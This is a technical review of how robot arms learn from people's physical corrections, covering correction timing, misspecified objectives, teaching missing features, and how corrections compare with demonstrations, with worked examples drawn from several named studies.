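The best evidence about the timing of physical corrections comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes. Their 2025 paper reports data from 60 people. Two later papers use data from 120 people in the same set-up, including 3,585 corrections.

People made these corrections by holding the gripper of a seven-jointed Kinova arm and guiding it towards the right hole, rather than by nudging it briefly. The arm followed the hand easily because it used admittance control, which measures a person's force and moves the arm in response. When the person let go, the arm planned a new path to the nearest hole. The researchers analysed only the first correction in each trial, so the data can show how a correction relates to what came before it, but not how several corrections fit together.

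In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, the researchers trained a neural network to predict when people would correct the robot. The network received seven measures of the robot's motion at each moment, including whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, how smoothly it moved, and how closely it followed the path a person might expect. It predicted corrections better than a network given only the path's efficiency, which noisily rational models often use to represent the quality of a motion. No single measure was essential, and removing the distance to the goal improved some predictions.

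The robot can reverse such a prediction to infer the goal. Suppose a person grabs the gripper and starts moving it in a direction that fits the red and blue holes equally well. The robot had been heading straight for red. Someone who wanted red would have had little reason to intervene then, so say the probability of intervening at that moment is 0.1 if the goal is red and 0.4 if it is blue. The researchers combine the two kinds of evidence as

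P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(grip and direction | goal)^0.2.

The grip and direction don't favour either hole, but the timing raises the probability of blue from 0.5 to about 0.75.

Combining timing with the grip and initial direction worked better than using timing alone or grip and direction alone, provided the person stepped in during the first 90 per cent of the path. When the researchers included later corrections, the combined method did worse than grip and direction alone. By that stage people often took hold of the gripper close to the goal, so its position already indicated the goal.

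Most corrections came late. Only 876 of the 3,585 began within the first 90 per cent of the planned motion, as Wang and Fitzgerald required, so timing may help with only about a quarter of corrections on a task like this. It could help more often when people can spot a mistake earlier. Someone can see that a cup is too high long before it reaches the table, but may not know which hole a robot is aiming for until it's nearly there.

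The method also assumes that, once the goal and the robot's path are known, the timing of a correction is unrelated to how the person grips and first moves the arm. The researchers found almost no correlation between timing and the horizontal position of the grip, but a correlation of −0.60 with its height. They considered height unimportant because the holes lie on a flat board, but it would matter a great deal for a robot that has to learn how high to carry a cup.

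### Preferences from before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 earlier corrections to train a function that gives a value to the robot's behaviour at each moment. They converted each correction into pairs in which one piece of behaviour should have a higher value than the other.

In the pairs from after the intervention, the corrected motion counts as better than the motion it replaced. The researchers tried comparing the two motions' average values, and also comparing the motions at 30 matching points.

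The pairs from before the intervention rely on timing. One version assumes that behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the next. The other assumes that behaviour improves up to a peak and then gets worse, so the program has to estimate when the peak came.

The probability that a person prefers behaviour a to behaviour b is Θ((V(a) − V(b))/0.1), where V is the value function and Θ is the cumulative normal distribution. If V(a) is 0.1 higher than V(b), this probability is about 0.84.

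The researchers tested each function on two tasks. The first, goal inference, was to identify where the person wanted the shape to go. Its score measures how far the function's probabilities were from the target ones, and zero is a perfect match. The second, forecasting, was to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table gives average results from the tests the researchers used to choose between versions of each function, and lower numbers are better.

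| Preference pairs | Goal inference | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| After: corrected motion better on average | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| After: corrected motion better at each point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: behaviour gets steadily worse | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: behaviour improves, then gets worse | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The pairs from after the intervention were best for finding the goal, and the pairs from before it were best for forecasting. Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the best version of each. The combination did well at both tasks but was not significantly better than the best single version at either. It outperformed an adaptation of MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of why people intervene, although the adaptation learned values instead of policies.

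The order of events carried information. Shuffling the values from before an intervention worsened forecasts for five of the six models, including the combined one. A robot that kept only the average quality of its recent behaviour would lose this information.

A weighted sum of the features did much worse than a neural network. With the point-by-point pairs, its goal-inference score was 1.574, compared with the network's 0.073. The features described the motion, such as its direction and smoothness, so a weighted sum may still be able to express how someone wants a cup carried. But the result suggests that a robot meant to learn from timing may need a more flexible model than the all-at-once update uses.

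Both tasks were easier than what a robot would face in use. The researchers gave the functions the correct goals during both training and forecasting. Every trial in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the model only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether they would. The learned values have not yet controlled a robot, so it is unknown whether considering the moments before a push leads to better behaviour or fewer corrections.

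### How the robot's record changes a push

The relevant context can include many earlier trials. Wang and colleagues' 2025 study varied how often the robot was right and whether its motion was legible, predictable or illegible. Legible motion exaggerates the arm's direction so that an observer can quickly tell where it's going. Predictable motion takes a short, efficient path, and illegible motion starts towards the wrong holes. Each combination of success rate and motion had ten participants.

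The researchers expected legible motion to help people intervene earlier and judge more accurately whether the robot needed help. They found no significant evidence of either effect. The robot's success rate mattered more. When the motion was legible, people corrected the more successful robot with an average of 16.1 per cent of its path left, and the less successful one with 4.4 per cent left. The difference was similar when the motion was predictable.

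A robot that treats an early push as a sign of a large error could therefore misread people as the robot improves. The researchers recommend that an unreliable robot rely mainly on the correction and give less weight to the motion before it, since people may have tolerated a lot of poor behaviour before pushing.

The effort behind a push wasn't a reliable clue either. For the worse robot, the correlation between effort and precision was 0.18 with predictable motion and 0.01 with legible motion. The statistical tests of timing and effort probably overstate how certain these differences are, because they treated all 1,950 corrections as independent even though each person made dozens of them.

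### When nobody pushes

Methods that learn from the timing of pushes often treat the absence of a push as approval. This is safe only if few uncorrected trials were mistakes, and the 2025 study's published figures on how many were mistakes are inconsistent.

| Published figure | Worse robot | Better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were mistakes | 4.1% | 7.1% |

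The worse robot was going to fail in 48 of each person's 64 trials. If people missed 11.3 per cent of these failures, they left about five uncorrected, along with nearly all of the 16 successes. About a quarter of the uncorrected trials would then have been missed failures, far more than the published 4.1 per cent.

The paper has probably swapped the labels of the two rows, because the figures are consistent if the labels are switched. If 4.1 per cent of the worse robot's failures went uncorrected, about two of its 18 uncorrected trials, or 11 per cent, would be failures. Switching the labels also makes the figures consistent for the better robot and for the four subsets of trials that the paper reports in an appendix.

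If so, people missed a larger share of the better robot's mistakes, as the researchers had predicted. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the first four trials. The better robot also seems to have saved people more work than the published error rates imply, since the study analysed about 47 corrections per person for the worse robot and 18 for the better one, a reduction of 62 per cent.

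The swap also reverses the paper's advice to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent. With the labels corrected, about 11 per cent of the worse robot's uncorrected trials were mistakes, compared with about 3 per cent of the better robot's. Even attentive people can leave many mistakes uncorrected if the robot makes enough of them.

### Measuring how much context matters

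Researchers can test conditional independence directly, because it's a claim about prediction. In Li and Canberk's studies, the researchers know each person's objective. They could train a model to predict each push from that objective and the robot's current trajectory, then check whether adding the previous push improves its predictions for new people. If it doesn't, the robot can safely interpret the pushes separately. The researchers could then add the seconds before the push and the robot's success on earlier trips, and see where the predictions stop improving.

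Better predictions wouldn't necessarily make a better robot, so tests should also have people correct robots that learn during the task. One robot could update after every push, and another could score the whole sequence. A third could wait until the person had let go for a second, then learn from all the pushes since the last pause. The delay would let a person squeeze the bag and restore it before the robot updated, but the robot would also respond later.

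All three robots should choose from the same large set of objectives and normalise their scores in the same way. People should correct one arm in some trials and two in others, since connections between pushes should matter most when a person can't fix everything at once. The researchers should record the total number of pushes and how often the robot squeezes the bag. If the robot that waits for a pause does as well as the one that scores the whole sequence, a designer doesn't need to build a library of best sequences.

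## What if the robot has no feature for what the person wants?

In Li and Canberk's grocery study, the right objective was always among the three the robot considered. A robot in someone's kitchen may not have the right objective among its options. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has only two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, and its path crosses an open laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. Their hand also presses down a little and tips the cup, so the features change by (0.06, −0.02). With α = 0.5, the all-at-once update changes the weights from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.53, 0.49).

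The arm still passes over the laptop, so the person pushes again. After ten pushes the weights are (0.80, 0.40), and the arm carries the cup lower and less carefully, still over the laptop. Two paths with the same height and tilt get the same reward whether or not they cross the laptop, so no setting of the robot's weights expresses what the person wants, a problem called misspecification.

Pushes can also accidentally change known features, such as the tilt, when the robot has every feature it needs, but a later push can then correct the weights. When the robot lacks the feature the person cares about, further pushes of the same kind only make the weights worse.

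A designer could add more features, or replace the list of features with a neural network. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* argues that these changes make the problem rarer but can't remove it, since even a complex model may leave out something a person cares about. The robot therefore also needs a way to detect when its model can't explain a push.

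### Why a full belief doesn't help

The robot in this example keeps only one best guess at the weights. Keeping a probability for every setting of the weights would not by itself reveal that something is wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares the settings with each other.

Suppose the robot considers two objectives, "the person cares about height" and "the person cares about tilt", and assigns them equal probability. The sideways push is very unlikely under either, with a probability of 0.002 if the person cares about height and 0.0005 if they care about tilt. Bayes' rule divides each number by their total, so the probability of the height objective rises to 0.8. After three such pushes it is 0.985. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 would have led to the same belief. The division keeps only the ratio of the two probabilities and discards how low both are, so the robot becomes nearly certain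 of the height objective even though neither objective explains the pushes well.

The remedy is to make the robot uncertain about its model of the person. In the 2020 paper, the robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, the reliability number in the noisily rational formula, instead of treating β as fixed. The paper also fixes the length of θ at 1, because otherwise larger weights could have the same effect as a higher β, and values of β wouldn't be comparable between objectives.

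Suppose the person in the example has ten possible pushes, and the robot initially considers β = 0 as likely as the value it used before. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so each push has a probability of 0.1 under both objectives. This makes the sideways push far more likely at β = 0 than at the earlier value, whichever objective is correct. After the push, the robot assigns a probability of about 0.99 to β = 0, and its probability for the height objective only moves from 0.5 to 0.504. A low β means that the person's behaviour looks random to a robot with these features, which can happen even when the person is careful.

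The 2020 paper illustrates this with complete demonstrations of carrying a cup, which a robot doesn't have to analyse in real time. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table led to the right weights and the highest β. A real person's demonstration of the same task also led to the right weights, but with a lower β. When a demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

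### Measuring wasted effort

Updating a joint belief takes too long while someone is pushing an arm. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, found a shortcut that runs during the task. They begin with the usual model of a push, with β left free:

P(u_h | ξ_r; θ, β) = exp(β(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²)) / ∫ exp(β(θ · Φ(ξ̃) − λ‖ũ‖²)) dũ.

Here ξ̃ is the trajectory that a possible push ũ would produce. To avoid considering every θ, the method first estimates how efficiently the person's push produced the observed change in the features. Someone who wants the cup lower has no reason to push sideways. If a much weaker push would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to do something else.

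The robot therefore searches for u*, the weakest push that gives the same feature counts as the real one. With a standard approximation to the integral, and leaving out constants, the logarithm of the push's probability is

−β(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β,

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

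The next table applies this to a robot that knows only about height. For simplicity, each push has just two dimensions, down and sideways.

| Push (newtons) | Weakest push with the same effect on height | Difference in squared force | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 down, 2 sideways | 10 down | 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 down, 8 sideways | 6 down | 64 | 0.016 |
| 2 down, 10 sideways | 2 down | 100 | 0.01 |

The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that the push was relevant, meaning that it was intended to change a feature the robot has. To make this possible, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of β̂ to the relevant pushes and another to the irrelevant ones. If a given β̂ is four times as common among irrelevant pushes as among relevant ones, and both kinds were assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the push is relevant is 0.2. The robot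 does this separately for each feature, because people often change more than one by accident.

Finally, it updates the weights by

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. It is the probability of relevance after one further adjustment. If the push was relevant, the new feature counts should score well under the person's weights. If it wasn't, the method treats the change in features as random noise around the current plan. The robot compares how well these two accounts fit the change. The new weights appear in that comparison too, so the computer has to solve for them numerically.

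With w = 1 this is the all-at-once update, and with w = 0 the weights don't move. If w is 0.2 for each of the ten pushes away from the laptop, the weights end at (0.56, 0.48) instead of (0.80, 0.40). The pushes still change the weights when they shouldn't, but by much less.

### Recorded pushes and live corrections

Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew by asking twelve people to push a JACO arm while it carried a cup. Each person corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle, with one push per trip. The arm followed a fixed path under impedance control and did not learn from the pushes. The researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of these features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another.

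β̂ was close to zero for irrelevant pushes. It was higher on average for relevant pushes (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), but varied widely. The irrelevant pushes still changed the robot's known features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as relevant would have learned from them.

That F statistic implies that relevance explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂. Averages are a crude summary here because the estimate becomes enormous when a push is almost perfectly efficient. Even so, a significant difference between two averages doesn't show that the robot can reliably classify a single push.

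Another study with twelve people tested whether using the estimate improved learning. It compared a robot that weighted each push by its estimated relevance with one that always made the full update. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In each pair, the robot had the feature that the person was correcting in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants didn't know how the two methods worked. When the feature was missing, they also had to correct any unwanted changes that their pushes caused.

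| | Robot has the feature | Feature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with relevance weighting, compared with full updates | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |

The learned weights followed the same pattern. People also noticed less unintended learning with the weighted method (F = 9.15, p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is reasonable, since a robot without a feature for tilt can't learn to keep a cup level by being more careful about height.

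The p-values are probably too small, as in Bajcsy and colleagues' study with ten people, because the main test (F(1, 187) = 7.8) seems to have counted all 192 trips as independent. The robot also used distributions fitted to the same kinds of correction on the same kind of arm, carrying a cup. A designer who adds a feature or changes the arm would have to record new pushes from people whose purpose the designer already knows.

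### When a clumsy push looks like an inexplicable one

The push in the middle row of this section's first table could have come from either of two people. One wants the cup lower but pushes badly because they are sitting at an awkward angle. The other wants the cup away from the laptop and happens to press down as well. Their pushes are identical, so no calculation based on the push alone can tell them apart.

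The method makes the robot learn little from either person. The argument for this is that the clumsy person can see that the cup is still too high and push again, more directly. The person worried about the laptop can't get what they want by pushing again, but the robot's other weights stay roughly where they were. Mehta and colleagues' user study offers some support, since the rule that ignored unexplained pushes had about half the regret of the one-at-a-time rule. But the robot may learn very slowly from anyone who always pushes at an angle, perhaps because of where they sit or how strong they are.

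The formula also gives harder pushes a lower β̂. Doubling the first push listed in the table to 20 newtons down and 4 sideways leaves its direction unchanged, but β̂ falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. A light touch away from the laptop, 1 newton sideways and 0.2 down, gets a β̂ of 1. So the robot gives this irrelevant touch more weight than a firm, nearly perfect push towards the table. The touch does little damage because it hardly changes the features. Discounting the firm push is more serious, since someone who pushes hard may be the person who most wants the robot to change.

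The opposite mistake is harder to catch. If a lamp hangs over the table, someone may push the cup straight down to get it under the lamp. This is an efficient way to change the height, so the robot confidently learns that the person likes the cup low. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a robot can mistake this kind of misspecification for slight noise, especially if its range of possible objectives is large. Only much more input can reveal the problem, because each push may fit some objective even though no single objective fits them all. For example, the person might lift the cup again once it is past the lamp. A robot that estimates β̂ from one push at a time could easily explain each push separately, so it would learn that the person likes the cup low and then that they like it high.

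A robot that detects that it has no feature for what the person wants could stop and ask if the two are carrying something together, or ignore the push and continue if it is working alone nearby. Ignoring the push returns the arm to impedance control, so the person has to hold the cup clear of the laptop all the way past it.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the person teach the robot the missing feature. If β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. To give a trace, the person guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, they start with the gripper directly above it and move outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. According to the paper's 2020 preprint, a person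 teaches the robot to keep a cup upright by starting with the cup upside down and turning it the right way up.

A small neural network learns the feature from these traces. It takes in the robot's raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and outputs one number, φ(s), for how strongly the feature is present in state s. The person never has to supply that number, which people are bad at doing. They supply only an order, because each state in a trace should have a higher value than the ones after it. The network treats the person as noisily rational about this order:

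P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed order as probable as possible. A trace of 31 states, about the average length in the later experiments, contains 465 pairs, so ten traces give the network 4,650 comparisons.

Training also pushes the network to give all the starting points the same high value and all the end points the same low one. Otherwise, the network could order the points within each trace correctly and still give the starting point of one trace a value of 0.9 and that of another 0.3, although both are directly above the laptop. Someone who can't start where the feature is strongest can tell the robot that the trace begins at, say, half strength.

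The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the push its existing features couldn't explain to update the weights. If the corrected trajectory reduces the new laptop feature by 0.30, with α = 0.5 the feature's weight becomes −0.15, and the robot plans a path that stays further from the laptop. The implementation uses the one-at-a-time update, so the accidental changes in height and tilt no longer affect the weights.

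Learning a feature this way is slower than learning a weight, because the person has to interrupt the trip and guide the arm several times before the robot can use their original push. But the robot can then reuse the feature on later trips, including ones where the laptop has moved, if the traces covered enough positions.

The network can only use what the robot measures. If its input includes the laptop's position, it can learn about distance from the laptop. Otherwise, it can at best learn to avoid part of the table, and it will keep avoiding that part after someone takes the laptop away. Too much input also causes trouble. The researchers found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. They therefore trained each feature on one or the other, so someone had to tell the robot what kind of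 feature was missing.

### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that lacks a feature could instead use deep inverse reinforcement learning, where it asks for demonstrations of the whole task and trains a neural network to compute the reward directly. This needs no separate step for features, but many different rewards can explain the same few demonstrations. A person who carries a cup around a laptop may care about the laptop, or may just like curved paths. Good demonstrations also never pass over the laptop, so they contain no examples of the states the robot most needs to avoid, whereas traces start in those states.

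*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) reports the fuller version of the experiments. The first tests measured how well a person familiar with the method could teach six features to a JACO arm, by comparing each learned feature with the correct one at 10,000 random arm positions. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table or from a laptop. A feature that discouraged the arm from passing over or between two objects needed more, and the network learned only its general shape.

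The researchers then gave the robot two features and left out a third, which was distance from the laptop, the table or the person. One version learned the missing feature from up to ten traces and set its weight from pushes. The other learned a deep reward from up to ten demonstrations. It also had the two known features, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

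The version with traces had a more accurate reward at every amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). It also planned better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). By the standard conversion, the choice of method explains about 36 per cent of the variation in reward accuracy but only about 2 per cent of the variation in path quality. Reward accuracy is measured over the arm's whole reach, including many places that a sensible path never visits, so a large improvement in the reward may make little difference to how the cup travels.

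The traces also had an advantage in the comparison that the amount of data doesn't show, because the person giving them knew exactly which feature was missing and taught only that. Someone who has just pushed a robot's arm away from their laptop probably knows what the robot is missing, but someone who only feels that it is moving "uncomfortably" may not. The researchers give comfort as an example of a feature that people might not know how to teach.

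### Features taught by novices

Twelve people who were new to the method but had technical backgrounds also taught features. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. After practising on one feature and seeing the result, each person gave ten traces for each of three other features. The features they taught were far more accurate than an untrained network (p < 0.0001). They were not significantly worse than features taught by experts in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), although twelve people are too few to rule out a real gap.

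When the robot lacked only one feature, combining a novice-taught feature with an expert's pushes led to a more accurate reward than deep learning from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). This advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its entire reward from several features taught by novices. Errors in separate features can add up, and a robot that relies on a badly taught feature may do worse than one without it.

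The researchers told the novice participants which features to teach and supplied the corrections themselves, so the participants never went through the whole process of seeing a bad path, pushing the arm, working out which feature the robot lacked and teaching it. Several said the mouse was the frustrating part, so a real arm might make the traces easier to give, but it wouldn't make it easier to work out which feature is missing.

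### Features from words and images

Telling the robot "not over my laptop" would be much quicker than guiding it through ten traces. QuickLAP lets people explain a push in words, but its language model can only choose among features on the robot's list. If the list contains only height and tilt, the robot still has no way to represent the laptop.

A language model could in principle write the missing feature instead. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the correct laptop feature was 0.3 metres minus the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, or zero if that is negative. A model that can write simple code could produce this formula from the person's sentence, and a vision model could supply the laptop's position. The 0.3 is harder to get from words, because it depends on how close this person will let the coffee come to the laptop. A single trace that ends at a comfortable distance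 would give the robot some evidence about that distance.

The robot could use the push to help check the proposed feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* suggests using the confidence estimate to decide whether to accept a newly learned feature, and the same test would work for one written by a language model. In the earlier table, the push of 10 newtons sideways and 2 down had a β̂ of 0.01 when the robot knew only about height. If moving straight sideways is the most efficient way to get clear of the laptop, the same push has a β̂ of 0.25 for the laptop feature. A proposed feature for the cup's speed would probably fail this test. But a feature for distance from a vase beside the laptop would pass as easily as the laptop feature, so the robot would still need the person's words, or another push somewhere else, to know which object they meant.

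## Do corrections teach better than demonstrations?

A person who wants a robot arm to carry a cup low can guide the passive arm through the whole trip by hand, without waiting for it to make a mistake. This is called a kinesthetic demonstration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of the best behaviour, independent of anything the robot has done, and a correction as an improvement to a particular trajectory.

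A demonstration covers the whole task, so a robot can learn from it even when its own plan is useless. But demonstrating well takes skill. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* points out that the person has to control both the gripper's position and the configuration of the entire arm at every moment, and keep them consistent over time. A person making a correction changes one part of the motion and leaves the rest to the robot. This gives the robot less to learn from, and what it learns depends on what it was doing when the person stepped in.

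### The options a person turned down

Jeon and colleagues formalize this difference with a framework called reward-rational choice, which treats every piece of feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. Each kind of feedback has its own options and its own grounding, a rule that turns each option into a trajectory whose reward the robot can calculate.

The options for a demonstration are all the trajectories the arm could follow. The options for a push are all the ways of displacing the arm, and the grounding is the deformation formula. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more cautious interpretation, which treats a correction only as an improvement. The only options are then the corrected trajectory and the one it replaced.

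In the first table in this reference, the feature counts for length and height are (5, 6) for the direct path and (7, 2) for the low path. A third path, added here, skims the tabletop and has counts of (10, 1). The weight on length is −1, and the robot has to learn the weight on height.

Suppose the person never makes mistakes and demonstrates the low path. That path is better than the direct path only if the weight on height is below −0.5, and better than the skimming path only if the weight is above −3, so the robot learns that the weight is between −3 and −0.5. If the person instead corrects the robot's path to the low one, the robot learns only that the weight is below −0.5 if it was following the direct path, or only that it is above −3 if it was following the skimming path.

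The next table shows what a robot would believe if it started with three equally likely weights and the person was noisily rational with β = 1.

| Feedback | Weight −0.2 | Weight −1 | Weight −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the low path | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Correction from the direct path to the low one | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Correction from the skimming path to the low one | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

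The low path is the best of the three only if the weight is −1, and the demonstration identifies this weight much better than either correction alone. But the two corrections together would raise the probability of −1 to 0.70, almost the same as after the demonstration.

This comparison assumes that people demonstrate as reliably as they correct. If guiding the whole arm is so awkward that β falls to 0.2, the demonstration only raises the probability of −1 from 0.33 to 0.36, which is less than either correction achieves. A demonstration is therefore more informative than a correction only if the extra options it rules out make up for the extra mistakes people make when demonstrating.

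The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the person can't reach far enough to guide the arm along the skimming path, they never rejected that path. A robot that assumes they did assigns the weight of −5 a probability of 0.11, when it should assign 0.47.

Demonstrations can teach some things that corrections can't. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a grid with a rug in the way. A demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because the person could have demonstrated a path that doesn't reach it. A correction doesn't show this, because every corrected path ends at the goal. Similarly, if an arm responds to a push by deforming its path between fixed ends, no push can teach it to put the cup down somewhere else.

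Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that could choose to request either demonstrations or comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. Across 50 true rewards, demonstrations were more useful at first but soon added little. Comparisons took longer but eventually identified the reward more precisely. An improvement has the same mathematical form as a comparison, so this gives some reason to demonstrate first and correct later. However, the simulated person demonstrated perfectly, and the robot chose informative pairs of trajectories to compare, whereas someone correcting an arm has to start from whatever it is doing.

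When a person can give several kinds of feedback, their choice among them is also informative. Someone who takes over the whole movement instead of nudging the arm probably thinks the robot's plan is too bad to fix. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a meta-choice. In their simulations, a robot that took it into account learned more from people who could either correct it or switch it off. But it made large errors when the simulated people chose the kind of feedback at random, so this approach would be risky with someone who knows only one way to teach the robot.

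### Better, but not the best

The robots in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* needed only small improvements from users. A person first watched the planned trajectory in a simulator, then could either pick a better one from a ranked list on a touch screen or move a single waypoint. On Baxter, a two-armed robot, they moved the waypoint by guiding the real arm, which supported its own weight so that it felt light. On the PR2, another robot, they dragged the waypoint on a screen. The robots learned between trajectories, not while moving.

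The researchers compared two ways of learning from this feedback. Their own algorithm, based on the preference perceptron, treated the person's trajectory as better than the robot's. The other, a version of maximum margin planning, treated it as a demonstration of the best possible trajectory. They scored each algorithm by the expert rating of its top trajectory as a fraction of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

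| How the algorithm interprets feedback | Grocery checkout tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| As the best trajectory | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The second algorithm did badly because it collected contradictory examples and treated each one as optimal. The two algorithms also differ in how they train, so the way they interpret corrections may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason not to store corrections as if they were demonstrations.

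In the user study, five people each taught Baxter ten grocery checkout tasks. They took an average of 5.5 minutes per task, selecting from the list about three times and correcting the arm about twice. They corrected the arm more often on harder tasks, where they needed to fix particular waypoints precisely. They rated the trajectories they had taught an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two other people taught the PR2.

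The study shows that people can teach a robot by making a few small improvements to its trajectory. It doesn't establish the researchers' claim that improving a trajectory is easier than demonstrating one, because no participant gave a demonstration.

### Filling in the rest of a correction

*Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) treats a correction as one point on a trajectory that the person has in mind but would find hard to demonstrate. The person watches the whole motion, chooses a waypoint and moves the arm to where it should have been. The robot then has to work out the rest of the intended trajectory.

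The robot finds the trajectory closest to its original plan that passes through the corrected waypoint and keeps the same start and end. The result depends on how it measures closeness. Suppose there are three free waypoints and the person moves the first by one unit. The waypoints move by 1, 0 and 0 under the Euclidean norm, and by 1, 2/3 and 1/3 under the velocity norm.

In the cup papers, the deformation formula starts from a force, and an early push lowered the path much less than an equal push in the middle. Here, the person sets the position directly. Under the velocity norm, lowering any one waypoint by one unit lowers the three waypoints by a total of two units, so the robot learns as much about height from an early correction as from a later one.

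Zhang and Dragan compared norms in simulated scenes with different numbers of objects, using 25 scenes for each combination. The simulated person always corrected the waypoint furthest from its ideal position. Spreading the correction widely worked better in simple scenes, but narrower changes worked better in cluttered ones, where a wide change could move the path towards other objects and teach the robot something the person didn't mean.

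They also had people teach a JACO2 arm to keep a cup low, over the table, and away from a laptop, with up to five corrections under each norm. They conclude that spreading the correction often matched people's intentions better, especially in uncluttered scenes, and led to more accurate learning. So a correction can supply more of what a demonstration would have shown if the robot fills in the rest well, but the best way to fill it in depends on the scene.

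### Learning from demonstrations, corrections and rankings

A robot can learn from more than one kind of feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey, describes a single method for learning from all three. The method replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that gives each state a reward, so the designer doesn't have to list the features in advance.

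The network learns by comparing each demonstration with alternatives, which a program creates by adding smooth random bends to the demonstration. The noisily rational formula, with β = 1, turns the network's total rewards for the demonstration and an alternative into P, the probability that the demonstration is better. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln P. If the network gives both trajectories the same reward, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the demonstration's reward is 2 higher, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

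Each kind of feedback supplies different comparisons:

| Feedback | What should score higher | What it should beat |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The whole demonstrated trajectory | Bent versions of it |
| Correction | The corrected segment | The robot's original segment, and bent versions of the correction |
| Preference | The trajectory the person ranked higher | The one they ranked lower |

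The total loss is the sum over all three kinds. It relies on a stronger assumption about corrections than coactive learning does, because the corrected segment has to score higher than its neighbours as well as the original. If someone lowers the cup only halfway, the network wrongly learns that halfway is better than slightly lower. The assumption about demonstrations is weaker than in reward-rational choice, because training compares each demonstration only with similar trajectories.

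The robot trains three networks on the same feedback and averages their rewards. When the networks rank two trajectories differently, the robot needs more information, so it can show the person both and ask which is better. The robot plans its motion with an optimiser that searches for the trajectory with the highest average reward, given the arm's starting position and, if known, its goal. This avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which could be slow or unsafe with a person holding the arm.

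#### What each kind of feedback added

Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught a seven-jointed arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Every version received six pieces of feedback. The version that used two of each of the three kinds had lower regret than all the versions with only one or two kinds (p < 0.05), so each kind added something.

Corrections alone led to lower regret than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot receiving all the demonstrations before it learned anything, whereas it updated its reward after each correction, so the next correction could address a mistake it was still making. Demonstrations might do better if people gave them one at a time and chose each one after seeing what the robot had learned. The ease of making a correction can't explain the lower regret, because a simulated person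 has no trouble guiding seven joints.

The learning method also matters. Behaviour cloning from six demonstrations did about as well as the reward networks from six corrections. The simulation therefore supports the claim that corrections teach better than demonstrations for this particular learner, but not for robots in general.

In another test, 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then ranked the two trajectories in each of ten pairs. These rankings significantly reduced regret compared with the demonstration alone, and they helped more when the robot chose the pairs than when it picked them at random.

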